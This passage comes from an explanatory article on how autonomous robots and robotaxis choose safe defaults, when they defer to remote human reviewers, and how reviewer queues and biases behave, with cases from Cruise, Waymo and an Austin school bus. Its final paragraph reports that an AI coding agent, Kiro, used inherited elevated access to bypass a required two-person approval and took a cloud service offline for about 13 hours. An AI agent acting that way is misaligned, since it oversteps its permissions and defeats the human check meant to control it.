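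The paper's claim that this removes the need for preprogrammed fallbacks and human intervention seems too strong. If the models don't predict a danger, the planned path may lead through it.

### Choosing without probabilities

When there are several possible defaults, designers need a rule for choosing one. The usual rule weights the harm from each outcome by its probability, but nobody knows the probabilities for an unseen kind of event.

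Suppose a delivery robot is halfway across a crosswalk when it flags an object ahead. It can drive on, creep forward or stop. As before, driving on into a hazard has a loss of 500 units and stopping in a crosswalk has a loss of 50. The losses for creeping forward are invented for this example. *Regret* is an action's loss minus the loss of the best action in hindsight.

| Action | Cost if harmless | Cost if a hazard | Worst cost | Largest regret |
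|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 500 | 500 | 450 |
| Creep forward | 20 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| Stop | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An engineer could make up a prior, such as a 2% chance that the object is a hazard. The expected losses would then be 10 units for driving on, 21.4 for creeping and 50 for stopping, so the robot should drive on. With a prior between about 5% and 43% it should creep, and above that it should stop.

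*Maximin*, a rule associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, uses no probabilities. Here it picks stopping, the action with the best worst case. *Minimax regret*, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks creeping, the action with the smallest maximum regret. With the 2% guess, the three rules lead to three different actions.

Maximin and minimax regret still require a list of what the object might be, and the designers may leave something out. Suppose the flag might also mean that an ambulance needs the crosswalk clear. In that case, the loss would be zero for driving on, 60 units for creeping and 400 for stopping. The worst loss from stopping is now 400, so the maximin choice changes from stopping to creeping. If the designers include every disaster they can imagine, each action has some catastrophic outcome, and maximin may no longer help them choose.

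The company can base its prior on the loose detector's flags, about 9% of which are right, instead of making one up. If every new event is a hazard, that 9% chance gives creeping the lowest expected loss of any action, at about 26 units. Creeping also has a tolerable worst case with or without the ambulance, so it is a reasonable choice in this example even if the 9% is somewhat wrong.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized learning agent that assigns a probability to each of many models of the world. The agent takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among them. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 98% to a model in which the object in the original table is harmless, and that in another model the object is a hazard. With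 β at 0.95, the agent considers only the harmless model and drives on. With β at 0.99, it considers both and stops.

The agent can also defer to a *mentor*, a person or a program known to be safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, not cause any event of a kind that has never happened before, even if its designers never specified which events to avoid. Roughly, some of the agent's models fit everything it has seen so far but predict disaster after the unprecedented event. If β is high enough, the agent takes these models into account and avoids the event. In the long run, the agent performs at least about as well as the mentor and rarely defers.

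Nobody could run this agent as it stands. The proof assumes that one of the world models the agent considers is correct, and that the mentor can act whenever the agent defers. A robot in a crosswalk may have to wait minutes for a person, so it would still need a default while it waits.

### The Cruise collision of October 2, 2023

One of the best-documented failures of a default involved an empty Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. Cruise's filing includes an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

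At about 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove through the intersection toward the far crosswalk, which a pedestrian was crossing against the signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, apparently because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and then fled. The table gives times in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

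| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.3 | The robotaxi classifies her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | It begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheels' rotation triggers another stop |
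| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the first impact, and that a human driver probably could not have either. Koopman is more critical and cites Exponent's own calculation that the robotaxi would have missed the pedestrian if it had begun braking when she landed in its lane.

The choice of default caused the dragging. After a collision, the software could make an emergency stop and stay put or pull over to the outermost lane. The choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed.

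As a precaution, Cruise's designers had the software treat anything the car hit other than a vehicle as a person, even an object it could not classify. The software lost track of the fact that the woman was a pedestrian, but this did not affect its response. Its error was in locating the impact. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors it relied on detected only her raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane. The software classified the collision as a side impact, for which the set response was to pull over.

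A map error contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but the map mislabeled the edge of the lane. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. It noted that an attentive human driver would have been aware of an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it had stopped for only a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them, and that no car should move after such a collision until the position of everyone nearby is known, including anyone who might be underneath. A companion paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging.

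The car pulled over because it had wrongly classified the event as a "side impact". Pulling over was meant to be the safe option, since it would bring the car to a minimal risk condition away from traffic. If a system has to classify an event correctly to pick the right default, the default can fail for the same reason as its ordinary rules.

Designers can guard against this by comparing the two possible mistakes. A car that stays put after a side impact blocks a lane, and another vehicle may hit it. A car that pulls over after a frontal impact may drag someone. Dragging a person is so much worse that the car should move only if it has good evidence that nobody is underneath, and failing to detect anyone is not good evidence if the sensors don't cover the area under the car.

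Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a software update that would have kept the car stationary. The company estimated that without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles by the time of the collision. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in that distance is 5% to 39%, so road testing on that scale would probably not have exposed the problem.

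Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company paid a $1.5 million civil penalty under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024. That November, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced that Cruise would also pay a $500,000 criminal fine (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

### Whether caution makes a system useless

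A robot that stops whenever it is unsure may accomplish very little, and it can get in the way of others, as robotaxis did when they stalled during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025. Cruise's cars had drawn similar complaints before the 2023 collision. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded cars may have encouraged the design decisions that led the car in that collision to move again so quickly, in which case the effort to make the default less disruptive also made it more dangerous.

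On an ordinary day, the delivery fleet's cautious stops cost far less than the misreadings they prevent. When snow sets off hundreds of false alarms, the stops cost more than they save, and the company needs a better threshold or a default that costs less than stopping.

A slower model can check each flag to reduce needless stops, as in AESOP. If GPT-4's error rates from the air-taxi test applied to the fleet, the check would cancel 18 of the 20 needless stops a day, saving about 72 units. But it would also dismiss 11% of the 1.9 new events that the detector catches, at a cost of about 105 units. The fleet would lose money even if the check were instant and free. At those error rates, the check would save money only where a stop costs more than about 6 units, as it does in a crosswalk.

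The company can also limit how much the default interrupts. An agent that holds one suspicious invoice can go on paying the others.

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision system lets the pilot fly low and takes over only when a recovery maneuver is about to become impossible. Its designers ranked staying out of the pilot's way above avoiding collisions, partly because pilots would switch off a system that interfered too often. Waiting that long works because the computer can calculate the last safe moment from a terrain map and the aircraft's motion. A delivery robot can calculate when it must brake to avoid touching a sheep, but not how close it can come before the flock bolts into traffic, so it has to stop earlier, and some of those stops will turn out to be unnecessary.

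## Deciding when to ask a person, and having enough people to answer

A robot that has stopped for a flock of sheep stays there until a reviewer answers or some other rule lets it move. The company has to decide which events are worth a reviewer's time and employ enough reviewers to handle them. The best theoretical results on asking for help address the first problem and assume that somebody always answers at once.

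### Asking a mentor when mistakes are permanent

Most learning algorithms work by trial and error, which is unsuitable when a single error can kill someone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask for help instead. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action or queries a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, which the agent never observes. The product of these probabilities for the actions taken is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of doing so minus its own.

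As T grows, a good agent's total regret should go to zero, and so should the share of steps on which it queries the mentor. To make this possible, the paper assumes *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's answer for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input:

|μ(x, mentor's action at x) − μ(x, mentor's action at x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and L is a constant. If L is 0.5, a robot that reuses an answer from an input at a distance of 0.02 adds at most one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe.

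This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's query rate goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. So in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking its mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help to identify it in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the agent makes 1,000 queries. It can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections, so it has to guess in the other 9,000 and chooses wrongly about 450,000 times. The average risk of a wrong action is 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of surviving all 450,000 is about 1 in 77,000.

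The agent can do much better if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern it can learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and has a finite *VC dimension*. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. For example, the class of policies "stop for anything taller than h", with one policy for each height h, has a VC dimension of 1, because no policy in it stops for a short object and drives past a taller one. The inputs must also be somewhat random. If an adversary can choose them exactly, the proof needs a stricter condition, a finite *Littlestone dimension*.

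Under either condition, a fairly simple algorithm achieves both goals. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, lowers the weights of policies whose actions differ from the mentor's, and picks a policy at random according to the weights. Before taking the action that policy chooses, the agent finds the most similar input on which the mentor took the same action. If that input is too far from the current one, the agent queries the mentor. It also occasionally queries the mentor at random to keep learning.

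Learning the pattern limits the number of mistakes, and local generalization limits the harm from each. Without local generalization, a single mistake could be fatal, so the problem is unsolvable even with a finite VC dimension.

The guarantee can take effect very slowly. Ignoring logarithms, the bound on the query rate shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(4n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe an input. To halve the bound, T must grow by a factor of 64 with one feature and about 4.4 trillion with ten. A real agent might do far better than these worst-case bounds, but the company cannot use them to forecast how many reviewers it will need next year.

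The 2024 result covers only safety, but a robot must also do its task, such as delivering parcels. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments where actions affect what happens later, some changes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. The paper illustrates the difficulty with an agent that must choose between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and has no way to tell them apart on its own.

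Their proof first converts an algorithm that gets feedback at every step into one that gets it only from occasional queries. It then adds the rule of querying in unfamiliar states, which makes the algorithm avoid catastrophe. Finally, it shows that any algorithm with this general guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Both the average shortfall per step and the query rate go to zero. The bound on the query rate is also better, but with ten features, halving the bound still takes about four million times as many steps.

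Both papers depend on a measure of distance under which nearby situations call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues argue that the agent needs only this measure, not a full description of the features behind it. Even that is a demanding requirement. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a network gave dogs almost the same features as cats, so an agent using those features would have treated the dogs as familiar and would not have asked for help.

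### Learning to defer

A more practical approach is to train a system on records of when people do better than it does. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced this under the name *learning to defer* in 2018. The training data contain the correct class of each event and the answer a reviewer gave. In a simple version, the system hands over an event when

P(reviewer is right) − P(classifier is right) > c

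where c is the same cost ratio as in Chow's rule, 0.8% for the delivery fleet. Suppose the classifier is right about dogs at dusk 96% of the time and reviewers are right 99.5% of the time. The gain is 3.5 percentage points, so the robot should ask. If the figures for strollers in daylight are 99.6% and 99.8%, it should not. Chow's rule is the special case in which the reviewer is always right.

A rule trained this way might not send sheep to a reviewer. The records contain no sheep, so the system extrapolates both probabilities from known classes. If a sheep's features resemble those of a dog in daylight, the system will estimate that the classifier is almost certainly right and won't ask a reviewer.

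Engineers can leave some known classes out of the classifier's training and train the deferral rule to send them to a reviewer, but real new events may look different from those classes. It is safer to keep a separate novelty score and ask a reviewer when either the score is high or the rule defers.

Standard deferral rules also handle each event separately. If a hundred robots encounter the same puzzling thing, they can send reviewers a hundred cases, however many are already waiting.

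### How long a robot waits

At 21.9 flags a day and 15 minutes per review, the fleet generates about 5.5 hours of work. If the robots run around the clock and one reviewer is always on duty, that reviewer is busy 23% of the time. With random, independent arrivals and review times that vary in the way standard queueing models assume, the average wait before a review starts is

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × average review time

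where ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy. This gives about 4 minutes.

The wait rises steeply as the reviewer gets busier. If all the flags arrive within a 12-hour day, the reviewer is busy 46% of the time and the average wait is about 13 minutes. In an eight-hour day, the figures are 68% and 33 minutes. Once ρ reaches 1, the backlog keeps growing. The snowy day with 600 stops would generate 150 hours of work, enough to keep more than six reviewers busy for 24 hours.

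The weakest assumption here is that robots flag events independently. Robots that all compute novelty scores the same way will tend to flag the same things, so a single event can set off many of them at once. Suppose 120 robots across the city flag an event in the same minute. Ten reviewers, who would be idle 98% of the time on an ordinary day, would need twelve rounds of 15 minutes, or three hours, to review every case. The average robot would wait 83 minutes before anyone looked at its case.

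If the system detects that the 120 flags have one cause, one reviewer can handle them as a single case in 15 minutes. Handling them separately in the same time would take 120 reviewers, which is too many to afford.

Grouping also concentrates the risk of a wrong answer. If reviewers are wrong about one case in twenty, 120 separate reviews produce six wrong answers on average. A single grouped review has the same average, but it has a 95% chance of producing none and a 5% chance of producing 120. At 500 units each, 120 wrong answers would cost 60,000 units. The company could have three reviewers independently examine robots in different parts of the city and release the group only if all three agree. This still takes 15 minutes.

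### The San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025

Waymo's fleet had a problem of this kind when a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, affecting 130,000 homes and businesses according to Fortune. Traffic signals started going dark around noon. Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also requested confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to cross, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its blog post about the outage.

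The arrangement worked for several hours. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual volume and answers began to take longer. The filing gives no reason for the timing, but the sun had set a few minutes earlier, which may have made the intersections harder to interpret. Some cars waited at dark signals for confirmation and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began parking cars or calling them back to the depot more quickly.

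Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but it made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic or other people's erratic driving.

People had to retrieve the remaining cars, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. In its account of a March 2026 city hearing, SFCTA reported that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

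In the first days, outside experts suspected that the cars had lost their cellular connection, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo later pointed to a backlog of requests instead. Koopman had told Fortune that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

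A dark signal was a familiar kind of event for these cars, which had a rule for it and usually applied it correctly. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that California loses power all the time. What was new was the number of cars sending requests about the same thing. A precaution that takes a few seconds when one signal fails can block streets when hundreds of cars use it at once.

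Waymo's remedy is to group many decisions about single intersections into one decision about a whole region. The company can now mark a region as blacked out and send that information to the fleet. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director quoted by Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, said that cars then don't need to contact remote staff at each dark signal.

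Waymo also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. This should work for the next blackout but may miss a surge in requests about something nobody has listed. A general alert would count requests of every kind. The delivery fleet averages about 0.9 flags an hour, so if flags were independent, six or more would arrive in the same hour less than once every three months. An alert set at six would rarely go off by chance, and it would work even if nobody knew what the robots were seeing.

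In May, California Public Utilities Commission staff asked Waymo for its procedures for protecting riders during operational disruptions, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). They approved the company's expansion in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, but staff ruled that road safety was a matter for the DMV.

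### How many people are on duty

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest public staffing figure. In February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. The agents wait in a shared pool instead of watching particular cars, and the system assigns each request to someone certified for that type of task. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in the Philippines.

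The ratio of cars to agents has probably changed since then. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) estimates the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October, and the November recalls covered 4,488. If Waymo still had 70 agents, 4,488 cars would be about 64 per agent, but it may have hired more.

The ratio of cars to agents is not enough to show how busy the agents are without the number of requests. If each request takes 30 seconds, an agent can answer 120 an hour, so 43 cars would fully occupy the agent if each made 2.8 requests an hour. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, found that all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Waymo wrote that requests per mile have fallen over time and that its cars resolve most requests before an agent answers.

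Judging by the available figures, a shortage of agents may not fully explain the December backlog. According to Waymo's letter, a typical interaction lasts only seconds. If each of the 7,000 crossings had produced a 30-second request, the total would have been 58 hours of work, or 50 minutes for 70 agents. This estimate is rough because nobody outside the company knows how many agents were on duty that evening, how many were certified for these requests or how long each request took. Agents also had to serve other cities and help cars stuck in traffic.

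In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that another possible explanation is a poor system for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests once they exceed capacity. He has seen companies in the industry with such systems, which can cause much longer delays than a lack of staff alone. He also noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents freed them would have mattered.

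### What to do when the queue is long

Answering requests in order of arrival is simple but often wasteful. If each case carries a fixed penalty per minute of delay, the total penalty is lowest when reviewers start with the case that has the highest penalty per minute divided by its expected review time. Suppose one robot is blocking part of a crosswalk, with a penalty of 6 units a minute, and needs a 15-minute review. Another is on a wide sidewalk, with a penalty of 1 unit a minute, and needs a 2-minute review. Their ratios are 0.4 and 0.5, so the reviewer should take the robot on the sidewalk first. The total penalty is then 104 units, compared with 107 in the other order.

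The estimated harm of delaying one car should include the delay to everything stuck behind it. A robotaxi that blocks five others may deserve priority over one that has waited longer at the curb, and one blocking an ambulance should come first. The simple ratio also fails when the harm rises suddenly at a certain moment. For example, a robot on a railway crossing needs help before the train arrives, however long the review takes. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since created a triage-type system for setting priorities.

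When cases are grouped, it helps to separate the question they share from the questions specific to each case. For example, a reviewer can decide once that the power is out across a district and that cars should treat dark signals as four-way stops, but each car still has to check whether its own intersection is clear. If the reviewer's decision also authorized every car to cross, the reviewer would be approving hundreds of maneuvers without having seen them.

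Every request also needs a time limit. If no one answers in time, the system should switch to another safe action and never treat silence as permission to proceed as usual. A robot in a crosswalk, for example, might wait ten seconds and then move slowly to the curb. According to Waymo's filing, its cars waited at dark signals until an agent answered, which works only if the answer comes soon.

The control center can automatically acknowledge each request and return an estimated waiting time, so the robot doesn't have to wait for the limit to expire before it acts. If the estimate is 83 minutes, a robot in a crosswalk should immediately start looking for a better place to stand.

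The truck company Aurora (2026) says its trucks must remain safe, for example by pulling off the freeway, if a remote specialist does not respond for any reason. Motional, a robotaxi company, keeps the car in a minimal risk condition and may send a field crew. Field crews have limited capacity too. In San Francisco, tow-truck operators told Axios they had been towing Waymo cars for hours.

An operator can also reduce the number of new requests. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can add staff, transfer work to another center or make fewer robotaxis available. The delivery fleet's operator could stop sending out more robots once the expected wait passes 20 minutes. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began, and a limit set in advance might have triggered that decision sooner.

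Even a well-staffed center can't help a car that has lost its connection. Several of the seven companies say that their vehicles will then pull over or reach some other safe state. Markey's office points out that this assumes a car can do so without the guidance it was asking for. Waymo's four remote centers protect it if one building is lost, but not if a city loses cellular service. Hundreds of cars might then look for space at the curb at once, and the operator couldn't tell them which should go first. Cars need a rule for this before they lose contact, such as leaving the main roads clear and keeping away from fire stations.

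## Helping the reviewer judge an unfamiliar case correctly

A robot's stop prevents a misreading only if the reviewer then recognizes the event as new, but the fleet's cost table counts every stop as preventing one. The loose detector sends reviewers about 1.9 new events a day. If reviewers mistook 30% of these for something familiar and told the robots to carry on, the misreadings would add 288 units a day to the fleet's total loss, raising it from 328 to 616. That is slightly more than the loss with the strict detector and perfect reviewers.

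Radiologists missed 30% of cancers in a test run during ordinary clinical work, so the figure is plausible. The company should measure its reviewers' error rate as carefully as the detector's.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case in which human review undid a correct default. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before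 the agent answered, and there was no crash.

This was a known kind of event, and it happened in clear daylight. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that Waymo had said its software remedy for school buses was complete by November 2025. Better recognition software would not have prevented this violation if the agent's answer still overrode it.

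The NTSB has not yet determined the cause and has added a similar incident from March 25 to the investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the agent had a US driver's license and whether the images arrived late. Neither a missing license nor a delay seems the most likely explanation. Waymo's agents without US licenses work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. The average delay to Waymo's domestic agents is 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when a bus is standing still, although the connection may have been worse that morning.

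### Why people miss rare things

People often miss things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this *prevalence effect* in 2005 by having volunteers search for a target in cluttered displays, somewhat like X-rayed baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have since found the effect with driving hazards, baggage images and mammograms, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

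Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested 14 radiologists by slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, so those 7 were visible. The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment.

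Psychologists separate two possible causes of such misses. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell targets from other things, and the *criterion* is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but rarity had no reliable effect on their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell targets from non-targets. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, a common sign of publication bias.

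The mammogram figures fit this only partly. The radiologists' false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the later session. By the formulas above, their criterion was stricter in the clinic (0.16 compared with −0.28), but their sensitivity was also lower (1.4 compared with 1.8). Inattention may also contribute to misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most missed rare targets to mind wandering.

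A reviewer, like the detector, should call an event new on fairly weak evidence, because for the fleet, missing a new kind of event is worse than mistaking a familiar one for new. A strict criterion would make sense for rare events if both errors were equally bad.

The detector makes the reviewer's job easier because new events are much more common among flagged events than among all events, but any particular new class is still extremely rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a phone game in which players look for 78 illegal items in simulated baggage X-rays. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They knew what to look for, whereas a reviewer has no such list for a new class.

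### Agreeing with the system

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

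| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice from an AI system can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a study of 223 health professionals whose accuracy fell below its baseline when the AI advice was wrong. The AI system was simulated, so the exact figures may not carry over to a real product.

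When an event belongs to a new class, any suggestion the system draws from its list of known classes is wrong. The reviewer's experience may not help much either. Someone who recognizes sheep may have no idea how a flock reacts to a robot, and someone who has never heard of a traffic break may be no better than the software at judging one.

People can also trust a system too little. In an airplane identification task, participants from West Point and from the general public rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). A test of reviewers should therefore count both the system errors that reviewers catch and the correct output they leave alone, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends. The company can isolate automation bias by measuring how often a wrong suggestion overturns a reviewer's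 correct first judgment, a measure described in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026).

### Too many false flags

Hospital software warns doctors about problems such as drug interactions and allergies. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues studied more than 150,000 outpatient alerts in 2014. Clinicians had overridden about half of them, and the researchers judged about half of those overrides appropriate. The danger is *alert fatigue*, in which people who see many useless alerts start to dismiss the useful ones too.

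A reviewer who dismissed all the fleet's flags without looking would be right 91% of the time and miss every new event, so the company cannot judge reviewers by overall accuracy. On a snowy day with 600 stops, only about 0.3% of flags would be for new events. A reviewer who had just dismissed 200 flags for dogs in the snow would be poorly prepared to recognize a flock of sheep as a new event.

### What the case file should contain

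The file should let the reviewer form an independent opinion. For the sheep, it might look like this:

| Part of the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Raw observation | Unedited video from ten seconds before the flag, plus the live view |
| Nearest known classes | Dog: four legs, but thirty animals moving as a group. Stroller: no wheels |
| Current action | Stopped on a wide sidewalk, blocking nobody |
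| Deadline | Four minutes, after which the robot backs into a driveway |
| Possible answers | Any known class, "none of these" or "can't tell" |

The reviewer should see the raw observation first and record an answer before the system's candidates appear. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI's recommendation made them less likely to rely on it too much.

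The system's reasons for rejecting a class can help or harm the reviewer's judgment. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce overreliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. "No wheels" is a good reason because the reviewer can check it at a glance. The reviewer can't easily check a distance of 17 in feature space, so the file could instead show a few training images of dogs beside the camera image.

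Reviewers should be able to choose "none of these" as easily as a known class. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions if doing so took extra effort. If "none of these" opens a long form and "dog" takes one click, reviewers are likely to choose "dog" too often.

Reviewers also need a way to take back an answer. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, gave half of their 20 volunteers a key for reversing their last response. When 2% of displays contained a target, volunteers without the key missed 31% of targets and those with it missed 10%. Those without the key had often noticed the target but responded too quickly. These volunteers averaged less than three seconds per display, so an undo button would probably help a remote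 agent who answers in seconds more than a reviewer who spends 15 minutes on a case. The button works only if the robot waits a moment before acting.

### Yes-or-no questions and open ones

The question in the Austin case combined two questions, whether the object was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could have meant that it was some other vehicle, that its signals were off, or that the agent could not see them, and the car had no way to distinguish these meanings.

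An open question, such as "What is in front of the car?", might have produced "school bus, stop arms out" or "delivery truck". The car could have checked either answer against its own observations and asked again if the two conflicted. An open question also lets a reviewer name something the designers never listed. However, a written answer takes longer, and the software has to interpret it. A reasonable compromise for urgent cases is to ask about one visible fact at a time, offer "can't tell" each time, and leave room for a comment.

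*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a visual search experiment that eliminated the prevalence effect by changing the wording of the question. Participants were asked which item most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. This question always produces a candidate, even when there is no target. The prevalence effect returned when other researchers added a second question, asking whether the candidate really was a target. An open question may get a reviewer to look properly, but it does not make the final decision easier.

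The system should also treat the answer as evidence that may be wrong. Suppose a car is 90% sure that it faces a school bus with active signals, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%

This is far too high for the car to drive on, so it should stay where it is and ask a second agent. Waymo told Markey's office that its cars can reject an agent's suggestion, but the car in Austin did not reject the one it received.

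### Second readers and planted cases

If two reviewers each missed 30% of new events independently, they would both miss 9%. The fleet's loss from wrong releases would fall from 288 units a day to 86, but this would require about 5.5 more hours of review. More robots would also wait unnecessarily if either reviewer could keep them stopped. With the radiologists' 20% false alarm rate, the share of harmless cases held up would rise to 36%.

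Real reviewers are not independent, because they share the same training and watch the same unclear video. Becker and colleagues report mixed results for double reading, which may also be too expensive in practice. The second reader should at least not see the first reader's answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study in which wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it supposedly came from an AI or a person.

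A second reader is also useless if the system can act without one. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents, mentions an Amazon coding agent called Kiro that had inherited an engineer's elevated access. Kiro bypassed the required two-person approval and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

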